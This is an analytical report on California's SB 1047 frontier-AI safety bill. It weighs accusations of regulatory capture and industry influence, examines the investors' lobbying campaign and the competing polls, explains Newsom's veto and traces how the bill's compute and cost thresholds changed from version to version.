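| Google | Opposed unless amended (early July) | Opposed |
| Meta | Expressed "concerns" (early July) | Opposed |
| Microsoft | No position of its own confirmed; linked to opponents through trade groups | No position of its own confirmed |
| IBM | Opposed (early July) | No new statement confirmed |
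| Anthropic | Amodei called it premature (June); the company proposed amendments (July) | Said the benefits probably outweighed the costs (August) |
| xAI | Unconfirmed | Musk supported it (late August) |

The July positions of Google, Meta and IBM come from an Assembly Judiciary Committee analysis that Transformer described. By September, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a research institute, Google, Meta and OpenAI had mobilised against the bill. They argued that it would hamper innovation by regulating how companies developed models instead of the harm people did with them. OpenAI added that national security was a matter for the federal government. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any of the bill's provisions, according to Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, a summary of his press release.

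Microsoft's position is the hardest to determine. Transformer counted it among the companies that either lobbied against the bill or belonged to trade groups that did, but cautioned that members don't always share their trade group's views.

Anthropic's position changed the most, and people on both sides misdescribed it. Its July letter offered to support the bill if Wiener made certain amendments, which many readers took as opposition. Calvin said the company was formally neutral. According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic CEO Backs New California AI Legislation, with Some Reservations*, Amodei wrote in August, after Wiener had made some of the changes, that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though he still had concerns. Alexander described this as coming out in support, which slightly overstates it.

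So Musk was the only clear supporter among the heads of these seven companies, and xAI was one of the newest of them. A barrier against newcomers ought to have appealed more to Google than to xAI. There is also no record of a company asking for the bill before Wiener introduced it. The closest evidence is Wiener's remark that some of the people who first talked to him about AI safety worked at AI labs. They could have been speaking for their employers, but they told him that voluntary pledges from the labs were not enough, which would have been an odd message for an employer to send.

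Alexander thought that the opposition of OpenAI, Meta and Google proved the accusation "exactly wrong". Their opposition is strong evidence against the claim that the leading companies wrote the bill, but it doesn't refute the claim that the bill would have helped them, which needs a separate answer.

### How a rule can help a company that opposes it

A company may oppose a rule that costs it $5 million even if the rule costs its rivals more, because it would rather have no rule at all or hopes to get a cheaper one by complaining. Its opposition shows what it expected to pay and perhaps what it feared would follow, but not how the rule would have affected its position against competitors.

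Calvin's defence of the bill unintentionally supports this argument. He said it mostly turned into law the safety commitments that large AI companies had already made to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. If so, the established companies had already hired people to do the work, while a newcomer would have had to start from nothing. Calvin also said that when executives ask for regulation, they often want the government to make everyone else do what they already do.

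He estimated that compliance would cost a single-digit percentage of what a company spent training a model, based on conversations with people he didn't name. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that would be between $1 million and $9 million. This would be a greater burden for a company training its first $100 million model than for Google, but few startups could spend that much on training. Senator Scott Wiener's office had already promised in its February announcement of the bill, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, that the duties would not apply to startups developing less powerful models. Calvin said that complaints about startups were part of the reason Wiener later added the $100 million threshold.

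The indirect harm to startups that build on freely released models is a more serious problem. In a letter to Wiener published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote that large companies would release fewer such models if SB 1047 made the original developer liable when someone else misused one. If Meta had stopped releasing its Llama models, some startups would have had to pay OpenAI, Google or Anthropic for access to their models.

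Calvin accepted that people could object to this in good faith, but replied that the bill did not cover any existing model. Even the largest version of Llama had cost well under $100 million to train, by the best estimates he had seen, and startups could keep using and modifying it indefinitely. Training was also getting cheaper, so the best open model below the threshold would improve every year. The bill also did not require developers to be able to shut down copies outside their control. These points limit the harm for the first few years. They are less reassuring for a startup that needs an open model as good as the best closed one, because that model would eventually cost more than $100 million to train.

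This indirect effect would have divided the large companies. Meta had the most to lose because it gave its models away, and companies that kept theirs private could have gained its users. Yet OpenAI and Google also opposed the bill, which suggests that they expected their own costs and legal exposure to outweigh any gain from Meta's difficulties. The bill's use of liability may help explain their opposition. A licence can protect its holders from new competitors, but a law that lets the Attorney General sue over a catastrophe most threatens the companies with the largest models and the most money.

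Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator presented themselves as defenders of small companies, but Transformer pointed out that both owned stakes in OpenAI. If they expected the bill to protect OpenAI from competition, they were campaigning against one of their own investments. They may have accepted this, since they had many more investments in startups.

Alexander also looked at the stock market. On the first trading day after the veto, shares of Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5% on average, the same as the Nasdaq. A prediction market had put the chance of Newsom signing the bill at about a third the day before, so the veto was partly expected, but it should still have moved prices if the bill mattered much to these companies. If investors had seen SB 1047 as a valuable barrier to competitors, Alphabet and Microsoft should have fallen. The test is crude, because a benefit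 of several billion dollars would barely affect the share price of a company worth trillions, and OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares. It is better evidence against the predictions of disaster than against a modest advantage for large companies.

### The accusations return in 2025

Both accusations came back in October 2025, shortly after Newsom signed SB 53. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had become the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". He was responding to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark about his fears of AI. Zeff (2025) reports in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that Sacks believed Anthropic was spreading fear to get laws that would benefit it and bury smaller startups in paperwork.

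Anthropic was the only major AI lab to endorse SB 53, so Sacks, unlike the critics of 2024, could point to a leading company that had publicly asked for the law. Zeff answered that a truly sophisticated strategy probably wouldn't involve making an enemy of the federal government. Sacks himself wrote that Anthropic had consistently positioned itself as a foe of the Trump administration, which makes it harder to see the company as merely looking after its profits. Wiener told Scaling Laws that smaller developers would have to publish only a summary of their safety policies, which is some burden but hardly enough to ruin a company.

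OpenAI raised the question of funding in court. It sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode, one of SB 1047's sponsors. OpenAI asked about the groups' communications concerning Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that after Musk sued to stop OpenAI from moving away from its nonprofit mission, several organisations had also opposed the company's restructuring. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case. Kwon said this raised questions about who was funding the groups and whether they were coordinating.

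It was fair to ask about funding, given how little advocacy groups have to disclose about their donors. But OpenAI also demanded Encode's communications about its support for SB 53, which are much harder to connect to a lawsuit over OpenAI's corporate structure. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that had not been subpoenaed, said OpenAI wanted to silence and intimidate its critics. He rejected the idea that Musk was behind these critics, noting that many safety advocates were also harsh critics of xAI. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that the subpoenas did not "seem great".

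OpenAI suspected different funders from those Ball and Reason had named a year earlier. Tallinn is the only donor to Encode documented before the end of 2024. Zeff's report contains no evidence that Musk or Zuckerberg gave Encode anything, and Zuckerberg would have been a strange backer because Encode sponsored SB 1047 and Meta had fought it.

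## The accusation that industry money defeated the bill

Supporters of SB 1047 had a plausible case that industry money defeated it. Both houses had passed the bill easily, and most polls found that Californians wanted it. Investors with stakes in the leading AI companies campaigned against it, partly with false claims. A famous academic repeated some of those claims after one of the investors had backed her startup, and members of Congress who had taken money from the technology industry cited her. Governor Newsom, who had friends and donors among the bill's opponents, then vetoed it.

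Catie Stewart, a political consultant who used to work for Wiener, suggested a motive for the veto in *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, a copy of Politico's report. She said that angering so many technology donors would be frightening for a politician thinking of running for president in the next four to eight years.

Much of the reporting behind this account is by one journalist, Garrison Lovely, who plainly favoured the bill. Lovely (2024) wrote in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* that "AI's capitalists" were defending their "perceived material interests" against civil society groups, workers and the public. He also covered the fight for The American Prospect and co-wrote "Lies and deception" with Transformer, so the three articles don't independently confirm one another. Readers can check many of his claims against what the opponents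 published.

### The investors' campaign

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) was campaigning against the bill by June 2024, a few weeks after the Senate approved it. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024) asked readers to read the bill, phone their Assembly member and complain on Twitter, where he said many legislators were listening. The firm also set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives. On the site, it claimed that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI development", as Transformer reported.

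That month, Y Combinator organised a letter from startups to the chairs of the Assembly's judiciary and privacy committees, according to *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* counts more than 130 startup founders among the signatories, while ITPro counts more than 140 companies. The letter contained the campaign's most notorious claim, that software developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

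Wiener answered both investors in a public letter on 1 July, calling the jail claim "categorically false" and "a scare tactic". A few days later, he told Fortune (2024) that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is".

Andreessen Horowitz sent him a 14-page reply on 2 August, signed by its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. The reply was more careful than the June material. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the bill put an unconstitutional burden on commerce between states, that federal law already punished people who made biological weapons or launched large cyberattacks, and that competitors might use public records requests to obtain confidential contents of safety audits. Ramaswamy also objected that the bill regulated developers who had not yet sold anything, whereas technology law usually applies once a product reaches customers. A court or legislature could have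 taken any of these points seriously.

His argument about startups was weaker. He wrote that the training costs of even early-stage AI startups "routinely exceed" $100 million, but his evidence was that several startups had raised more than $100 million from investors. The threshold applied to the cost of training one model, whereas a startup also has to use the money it raises to pay for staff, offices and running its product, and it may train several models.

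In December, Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), said that a venture capitalist obviously has a bias and should not lead the debate, but "in that case I was actually driving the conversation" (Brice, 2024, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*). This is good evidence that the firm shaped the public argument, but weaker evidence that it influenced the veto, since Casado had no way of knowing what had decided it. Scott Alexander thought a16z got most of the attention on Twitter but may not have been the opponent with the most political clout.

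### Could developers have gone to jail?

The jail claim referred to Section 22603(f) of the bill. As Ramaswamy quoted it in August, the clause required a developer to certify in writing what critical harms a covered model might reasonably cause, and how likely the developer's safety protocol was to fail to prevent them. Someone at the company had to sign the certification under penalty of perjury.

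Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that a person commits perjury in California by wilfully stating that something is true while knowing that it is false. Suppose a developer had tested a model, found that it gave no help with biological weapons and certified that result, and a terrorist had later got such help from the model. The certificate would have been wrong, but nobody would have committed perjury, so Y Combinator's claim about this kind of case was false. If the tests had revealed the danger and an executive had certified that they had not, a prosecutor could have charged the executive with perjury.

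Andreessen Horowitz more or less conceded this. Ramaswamy wrote that Wiener was "generally correct that perjury requires purposeful conduct", but argued that executives would have to swear to uncertain judgments about risk and would worry about prosecution if they left something out. Their lawyers, he said, would then tell them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the certificates useless. That is a reasonable prediction about cautious executives. Brookings adds that some people feared an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the clause, though California rarely charges anyone with perjury and convicts even fewer.

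The firm had phrased its claim more carefully than Y Combinator had, saying that the bill would impose "civil and in some cases criminal liability" on startups and their founders. This was accurate for any startup that trained a covered model and lied about it. But few if any of the founders who signed Y Combinator's letter were likely to spend $100 million training a model, so the clause probably would not have applied to them.

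In June, Midha had also claimed that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for anything hazardous. The bill required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty. Ramaswamy quoted that definition in August, so the firm knew about it by August at the latest.

The claim that the shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI is harder to judge, and here Lovely was too quick to call the opponents liars. Developers cannot switch off copies of a model that other people have downloaded. Wiener said he had never meant to require that, and he amended the bill in June to say so. Brookings found the amended text still ambiguous, because it limited the shutdown duty to modified and unmodified copies "controlled by a developer" in one place but applied it to "a covered model" without that limit in another. The August amendments added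 the missing limit.

Those amendments also replaced the threat of perjury charges with ordinary civil liability for false statements to the government, so the jail claim was no longer accurate when the bill reached Newsom. The claim may already have hurt the bill by then, because it had helped turn many founders against it.

### Opponents' financial interests

On 5 July, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) wrote in *The Little Tech Agenda* that the political efforts of their firm, a16z, were "entirely focused on defending Little Tech", meaning startups rather than large established companies. But a16z and Y Combinator both owned stakes in OpenAI, and Lovely pointed out that a16z was also invested in Facebook, where Marc Andreessen sat on the board. The "Little Tech" label therefore left out an important part of the firm's interests. It was still partly accurate, because Ramaswamy put the firm's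 holdings at nearly 100 AI developers, most of which would have been small companies that might depend on models released by someone else.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor often called the "godmother of AI", had a less visible interest. In an opinion article in Fortune on 6 August, she wrote that SB 1047 would harm universities, the public sector and small companies, and that its "kill switch" would devastate open-source development. Neither she nor Fortune told readers that a16z had invested in her AI startup, which was worth about $1 billion, though readers should have been told. But Li also had academic reasons to care about open models, which her students used, and there is no evidence that the firm asked her to write the article.

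The opponents also hired people who knew Newsom. a16z hired the lobbyist Jason Kinney to seek a veto, according to The American Prospect, which relied on a report in Fast Company. In 2020 Newsom went to Kinney's birthday dinner at the French Laundry, an expensive restaurant, in breach of the state's Covid rules. Kinney co-founded the Sacramento firm Axiom Advisors in 2019, according to Capitol Weekly, but it is unconfirmed whether a16z hired the firm or only Kinney. Y Combinator, which had never formally lobbied in California before, hired its own lobbyist with close ties to Newsom, but the Prospect did not name that person.

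The dinner helped fuel a campaign to remove Newsom from office in 2021. Ron Conway, an opponent of SB 1047, gave $200,000 to help Newsom survive it and rallied technology companies to his side, according to Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander thought Newsom owed Conway favours, but admitted he did not fully understand why Conway cared about this bill.

All of this shows that the opponents could get access to Newsom, but there is no public account of what Kinney or Conway said to him about SB 1047 or how he replied.

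### What the polls asked

Each side cited a poll to support its claim that the public agreed with it. The supporters' favourite figure, 77%, comes from David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). The opponents' poll is Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024). Neither pollster's memo names a client, but the Prospect reported that CAIS's lobbying arm had commissioned the first poll and identified the second as the California Chamber of Commerce's.

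The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation and shared a donor with the CAIS Action Fund, ran several polls of its own. Its July poll, *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), found 59% in favour of the bill and 20% against, with Republicans in favour by 44% to 33%. In September Economic Security Project Action, a co-sponsor of the bill, commissioned a national poll, which it announced in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024).

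| Dates (2024) | Paid for or run by | Sample | What respondents read or heard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–22 May | CAIS's lobbying arm; David Binder Research | 800 likely California voters | Safety tests for the most powerful systems and safeguards against catastrophe; no opposing argument | 77% support |
| July | AI Policy Institute | California voters; number unconfirmed | Safety tests and liability, with arguments from both sides | 59% support, 20% oppose |
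| Early August | AI Policy Institute | California voters; number unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | 65% support, 25% oppose |
| 9–12 August | California Chamber of Commerce; Rosenblatt | 1,005 likely California voters | A new state agency, fines on startups and the loss of jobs; no supporting argument | 28% support, 46% oppose |
| Late August | AI Policy Institute | Unconfirmed | Opened with the same description as in July | 70% support |
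| 11–13 September | Economic Security Project Action; YouGov | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | Almost the same description as in May, with a note on national effects | 80% want Newsom to sign |
| 13–14 September | AI Policy Institute, with wording agreed by Dean Ball | 1,018 likely California voters | The bill's duties and enforcement, with arguments from both sides | 62% support, 25% oppose |

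The first and fourth polls show how much the wording mattered. In May, the pollster described a proposal under which companies building "the next generation of most powerful AI systems" would have to test them before release. If the tests showed that a system could shut down the power grid or help create biological weapons, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards". Few people would oppose such a proposal, and the question didn't mention any reason to oppose it.

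In August, the pollster first told respondents that AI could bring the state $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs in five years. They then read that SB 1047 would set up a new state agency, that small startups could face fines in the tens of millions of dollars for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and that such rules might drive companies and jobs out of California. The question did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or any other reason for the bill, or the $100 million threshold that would have exempted small startups.

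Support was 49 points lower in the August poll than in the May one. The wording explains only part of that gap. The August poll offered a "neutral" answer, which 26% of respondents chose, and the two pollsters used different methods. The investors' campaign had also begun between the two polls, so opinion itself might have changed. But the AI Policy Institute found majorities for the bill before and after the August poll, which makes a sudden collapse in support very unlikely.

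The last of these polls is the best. The AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* describes how the institute wrote the questions with Ball, the bill's most thorough critic. The main question covered the new board, the Attorney General's powers and the possible harm to open-source AI. Support was still 62% overall and 53% among Republicans. When the question named prominent people on each side, 48% supported the bill, 33% opposed it and 19% were unsure. So most Californians probably liked the idea of the bill, but many of them did not hold that opinion very firmly.

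The polls therefore support part of the case against Newsom, since he vetoed a bill that voters favoured when a pollster described it fairly. But a governor has much less to fear from voters who form an opinion while answering a survey than from a few people who care intensely, so the polls don't show that it was money that outweighed public support.

### Academics and members of Congress

Much of the opposition came from people who were not investors or lobbyists. CalChamber reported that faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students from seven University of California campuses, along with others from Stanford and the University of Southern California, signed a statement against the bill. They worried that companies would release fewer open models for researchers to study, and they called AI risk forecasting unscientific. Lovely criticised the statement for repeating the shutdown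 claim, but he did not allege that the industry had organised it or paid the signatories.

Other academic critics did have ties to companies, including Li and the Berkeley professor Ion Stoica, who co-founded the AI company Databricks. Stoica told The Markup that if the bill passed, open models from abroad, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. But Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent researchers, supported the bill, so Newsom could not have decided simply by following the experts.

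Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, also opposed the bill. Its president, Mark Surman, told Roll Call that a developer who had tested a model properly might still be liable for what someone else did with a modified version (*Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, 2024). Mozilla has long defended open-source software, although it gets most of its revenue from a search deal with Google.

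Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August opposing the bill, and noted that she rarely contacted the state legislature about its bills. Wiener replied four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that her letter was the first he had heard of her concerns. On 15 August she and seven other California Democrats urged Newsom to veto the bill. They argued that methods for measuring AI risks were still at an early stage, and that the bill dealt with extreme scenarios while neglecting disinformation and deepfakes. Politico reported that she also wrote to the Assembly's speaker and contacted other legislators before an important vote. Newsom and Lofgren sat together at the Democratic National Convention a few days after the letter to him.

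Lovely calculated that Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna had received about $4.2 million over their careers from AI companies, AI investors and software companies whose trade groups opposed the bill. Google was the largest source, at nearly $1 million, and Lofgren's daughter worked on its legal team. The total includes gifts from the companies' employees. All three members represented parts of Silicon Valley, where many voters work for such companies, so some money of this kind was to be expected. Lovely did not analyse donations to the other five who signed, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa, and he reported no industry ties for them.

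Nancy Pelosi came out against the bill on 16 August. Her household owned between $16 million and $80 million of stock and options in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia in 2023, so she too had a financial interest. But Politico reported that many people saw her statement as an attempt to undercut Wiener, who was expected to compete with her daughter for Pelosi's seat. If they were right, one of the bill's most powerful opponents had reasons that had little to do with AI or money.

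Supporters also traced how arguments moved from one opponent to the next. The House members cited Li's article, Pelosi cited both, and OpenAI's letter then cited Pelosi and the House members. Newsom could hear the same objection from a professor, eight members of Congress and a former Speaker of the House, which made its sources look more independent than they were. But the citations go back only as far as Li. The claim that she got her argument from a16z is an inference from the firm's investment in her company, and she could have reached it by reading the bill's ambiguous text herself.

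### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

Newsom objected mainly that SB 1047 used size and cost to decide which models to regulate. In his veto message he warned that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether people used a system in a high-risk setting, for important decisions or with sensitive data, and that it would hold a large model to strict standards even for basic tasks. He pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

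Alexander found it impossible to believe the first objection, that the bill failed to regulate small models. He wrote that the bill's critics had demanded a guarantee that it would leave small models alone, and that nobody had opposed it for failing to regulate them. He was right about the politics, but the objection was less strange than he made it sound. Midha had complained in June that judging what a model can do by the computation used to train it was like judging a car by the amount of steel in it. He feared that a threshold based on computation would soon catch startups, while Newsom feared that it would miss dangerous small models, but both concluded that the state should pay more attention to how people use AI.

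That conclusion was what the industry had asked for, but it was also close to what some of the academics and House members wanted, so the message alone doesn't show whom Newsom had listened to. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which also uses a compute threshold but requires much less of developers. This suggests that he could accept a threshold if he liked the rest of the bill, which casts some doubt on how much the size objection mattered.

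Newsom's views also predate the investors' campaign. At a symposium in May 2024, before Midha's interview and the startup letter, he warned legislators that California could put itself "in a perilous position" by over-regulating AI, though he added that the state had "an obligation to lead". He had already resisted restrictions on self-driving trucks. In September he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce and a close friend, that he did not want California to lose its dominance in AI. Politico called the veto one of his least surprising moves of the year.

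The industry's money may have mattered most through its effect on state tax revenue, which doesn't appear in any lobbying report. California relies heavily on income tax from wealthy residents, whose earnings rise and fall with the technology industry. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told Politico that Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill that this industry and so many local figures opposed. A governor who fears losing tax revenue can side with an industry without anyone paying or even calling him, so the industry would have had this power even if a16z had never hired a lobbyist.

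The same companies and investors lobbied the legislature for months and still lost heavily in both houses, which weakens the claim that lobbying decided the matter. They did win amendments, and some members may have voted for the bill because they expected Newsom to veto it. Persuading one governor is also easier than persuading a majority of 120 legislators, particularly for people who already know him. But Newsom signed 17 other AI bills that session, according to a lawyer quoted by Roll Call, so he was not blocking every rule that technology companies might dislike.

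The evidence establishes that investors with large stakes in AI misled the public about the bill and had access to Governor Newsom. Their campaign plausibly helped bring about the veto by making the bill controversial and giving Newsom respectable critics to agree with. But no record connects a payment, a promise or a particular conversation to his decision, and he might well have vetoed SB 1047 without the campaign.

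## Bill versions and letters: who asked for each change to the thresholds

Wiener and the legislature's committees changed the thresholds in public, so each change has a date, and we can check who had asked for something similar beforehand. It is harder to say what persuaded Newsom to veto the bill, because he made that decision in private.

The thresholds set the bill's scope, meaning who would have to obey it. Wiener made many concessions in 2024, but most of them changed the bill's duties rather than its scope.

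### The definition from February to September

LegiScan lists twelve versions of SB 1047. The table shows how each one defined a covered model.

| Version (2024) | Compute threshold | "Similar performance" clause | Cost threshold | Fine-tuning threshold | Who could revise the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | 10^26 operations | Yes, with a second clause on general capability | None | None | Nobody, though standards bodies helped to define "similar" |
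| 20 March | 10^26 | Yes, measured against a 10^26 model of 2024 | None | None | Nobody |
| 8, 16 and 30 April | 10^26 | Probably as in March | Probably none | Probably none | Probably nobody |
| 16 May | 10^26 | As in March | None | None | Nobody |
| 5 June | 10^26 | Removed | $100 million | 25% of the computing used for the original model | Nobody; the cost threshold rises with inflation |
| 20 June and 3 July | 10^26 | None | $100 million | 3×10^25 operations | Frontier Model Division from 2027, for computing only |
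| 19 August | 10^26 | None | $100 million | 3×10^25 operations and $10 million | Government Operations Agency from 2027, for computing only |
| 22 August and 3 September | 10^26 | None | $100 million | 3×10^25 operations and $10 million | As on 19 August |

The April entries are inferences. The wording Wiener struck out in June matches what the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted from the March version, so the versions in between almost certainly kept it.

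The compute threshold for new models stayed at 10^26 throughout. Wiener and the committees changed the other tests, which affected who would have had to comply.

### Where 10^26 came from

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in April 2024 that SB 1047 used the same threshold, and the law firm Foley & Lardner made the same point about the July version.

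The bill's wording also matches the order's. Both use the phrase "integer or floating-point operations", and the bill's definition of a large computing cluster follows the order's almost word for word, including machines "transitively connected" by networking of over 100 gigabits per second and a capacity of 10^20 operations per second. Whoever drafted this part of SB 1047 evidently worked from the order, but Wiener had already proposed using computing power as the test in September 2023, before the order was issued.

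SB 1047's compute threshold came from the White House's executive order on AI, so neither the sponsors nor the AI companies invented it for the bill, though one of them may have suggested copying it. Showing that donors or companies were behind the number would require evidence that they influenced the White House, which is a separate investigation. The choice to copy it still mattered, because the order mainly required companies to report, while SB 1047 would have exposed them to lawsuits.

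Wiener explained the threshold of 10^26 operations to the Senate committee. He said that a model's average performance rises predictably with the computing used to train it, and that the largest models so far had used only about 10^25 operations. Safety tests suggested that those models were not yet dangerous but showed warning signs, so he thought it prudent to start testing beyond 10^26, where nobody had any experience.

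The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold, 10^25, as the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out in June. At that level, SB 1047 might have applied immediately to the most advanced models on the market. A sponsor who wanted the widest possible law, or a company hoping to burden rivals just below the frontier, would have preferred the European threshold.

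### The claim that CAIS wanted 10^23

Dean Ball claimed that CAIS had recently proposed strict rules starting at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the bill's compute threshold. The claim is unconfirmed, and no CAIS document containing the figure has been identified.

A threshold of 10^23 operations would have covered far more models than one of 10^26. In its 2 August letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz cited the research group Epoch AI's count of fewer than ten models above 10^23 in 2021 and more than 40 in 2023. Wiener said no model had yet reached 10^26.

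Biden's order contained a second, lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. A CAIS proposal to regulate biological models at that level would have been much less sweeping than one for all AI. Ball also did not say that CAIS had asked Wiener to put 10^23 in SB 1047.

### The "similar performance" clause

As Wiener introduced it, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) also covered a model below its computing threshold if the developer could reasonably expect it to perform about as well as models above the threshold on common benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. It also covered models that fell short on one benchmark but had "otherwise similar general capability".

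By 20 March, Wiener had tied the bill's test to the performance that 10^26 operations could achieve in 2024. That level stayed fixed while training methods kept improving. If better methods halved the computing needed to reach it every year, a developer could have trained a model to that level by 2027 with an eighth as many operations, or 1.25×10^25, and the bill would have covered that model too.

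The clause was meant to keep dangerous models within the law as training became more efficient, but it would also have covered smaller companies as they caught up with the leaders. It comes closer than anything else in the bill's versions to the barrier against newcomers that critics described. At first it would have covered very few models. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, a blog post defending the early text, argued that no open model then available would have counted.

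Critics and supporters of the bill both disliked the clause's vagueness. The Foundation for American Innovation's *California's Push to Regulate AI Goes Too Far*, an article from a think tank that favours lighter rules, complained that regulators would decide what "similar" meant. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that found the bill reasonable overall, suggested simpler criteria for covered models. Neither piece is dated precisely enough to link to an amendment.

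Before the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing on 2 April, a coalition of industry associations led by CalChamber told the committee that there was "little to no certainty" about what the definition meant in practice and predicted that the thresholds would be obsolete within a year. In their analysis for the hearing, the committee's staff agreed that the clause lacked clarity and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted as common. Wiener promised to make it clearer which models the bill would cover.

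Two months later he removed the clause. The 5 June text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) required a new model to pass both remaining tests, more than 10^26 operations and a cost of more than $100 million. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, called this a "big change that severely weakens" the bill. He was right that the change was big. The old wording required a model to meet only one of the alternative tests, so a cheap model could be covered if it performed well, but the new wording excluded cheap models regardless of performance.

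CalChamber's coalition can claim some credit for the removal of the clause. The committee agreed with the coalition's complaint, and Wiener promised to address it, then deleted the clause. He could have kept his promise by naming the benchmarks instead, and nobody has publicly explained why he didn't.

### Who asked for $100 million

The $100 million figure came from Wiener's side. His office's description of the bill on the California State Senate website put the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations at over $100 million. Akin Gump's *California Introduces Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a law firm's notice dated 8 February, gave the same figure. The figure was used in February to argue that small companies had nothing to fear, and Wiener added it to the bill in June.

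It is less clear who wanted Wiener to add a minimum cost. Nathan Calvin said that complaints about startups were part of the reason, but he did not say whose. In the objection the Senate committee quoted, the coalition raised uncertainty and the link between size and risk but did not ask for a minimum cost. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator began their public campaigns in June, and neither is known to have written to Wiener about the thresholds before June 5.

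The change seems to have been Wiener's own, since it came after the Senate passed the bill and before the first Assembly committee heard it. He may have been preparing for opposition in the Assembly, or somebody may have spoken to him privately.

### What the cost threshold would have excluded

A chip that performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second would take 2.5×10^11 seconds, or about 69 million hours, to perform 10^26 operations. A company would spread the work over tens of thousands of chips, but the total number of chip-hours would be the same. At $2 per chip-hour, they would cost about $139 million. The speed and rental price are round numbers for illustration, since chips and prices vary.

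At that price, any new model above 10^26 operations also costs more than $100 million, so the cost threshold excludes nothing that the compute threshold would have covered. This fits Foley & Lardner's view that the two figures were roughly equivalent in 2024.

At $1.44 an hour, 69 million chip-hours cost about $100 million. Below that price, a developer could exceed 10^26 operations but spend less than the cost threshold, so the bill would not cover it. The table does not adjust for inflation, which would have raised the cost thresholds a little each year from 2026.

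| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Amount of training at which a new model becomes covered | Cost of fine-tuning with 3×10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $139 million | 10^26 | $42 million |
| $1.44 | $100 million | 10^26 | $30 million |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.4×10^26 | $21 million |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.9×10^26 | $10 million |
| $0.20 | $14 million | 7.2×10^26 | $4 million |

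A faster chip has the same effect as a lower price. If a new chip did twice as much work for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations would cost about $69 million, as in the third row.

Cheaper computing would therefore have helped companies a few years behind the leaders. A startup that trained a model with 10^26 operations for $35 million would have had no duties under SB 1047, even if Google had needed to comply for a similar model it built earlier. Andreessen Horowitz cited an estimate that the computing used to train AI models was growing about fourfold a year. If that continued, the leaders' largest models would have kept costing more than $100 million unless prices fell just as fast.

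The leading companies would also have benefited, because their smaller models would not have been covered. But the cost calculation gave large companies no advantage. Developers had to use average market prices for cloud computing, so Google could not have avoided the threshold by making its own chips cheaply. The test also did not depend on the company's size, whereas Wiener's next bill, SB 53, added a revenue test, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

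The cost threshold could exempt a dangerous model because it was cheap to train. The Assembly committee's staff acknowledged this in June 2024, writing that the legislature might need to change the threshold if models trained with 10^26 operations turned out to be dangerous and cost less than $100 million.

Andreessen Horowitz called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless" and feared that falling costs would bring more startups within the law. But training a model of a given size gets cheaper each year, so a startup training one would become less likely to reach the threshold. The firm would be right about a startup that kept up with the leaders' spending, but that startup would be spending over $100 million on a single model.

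### The Assembly committee's amendments

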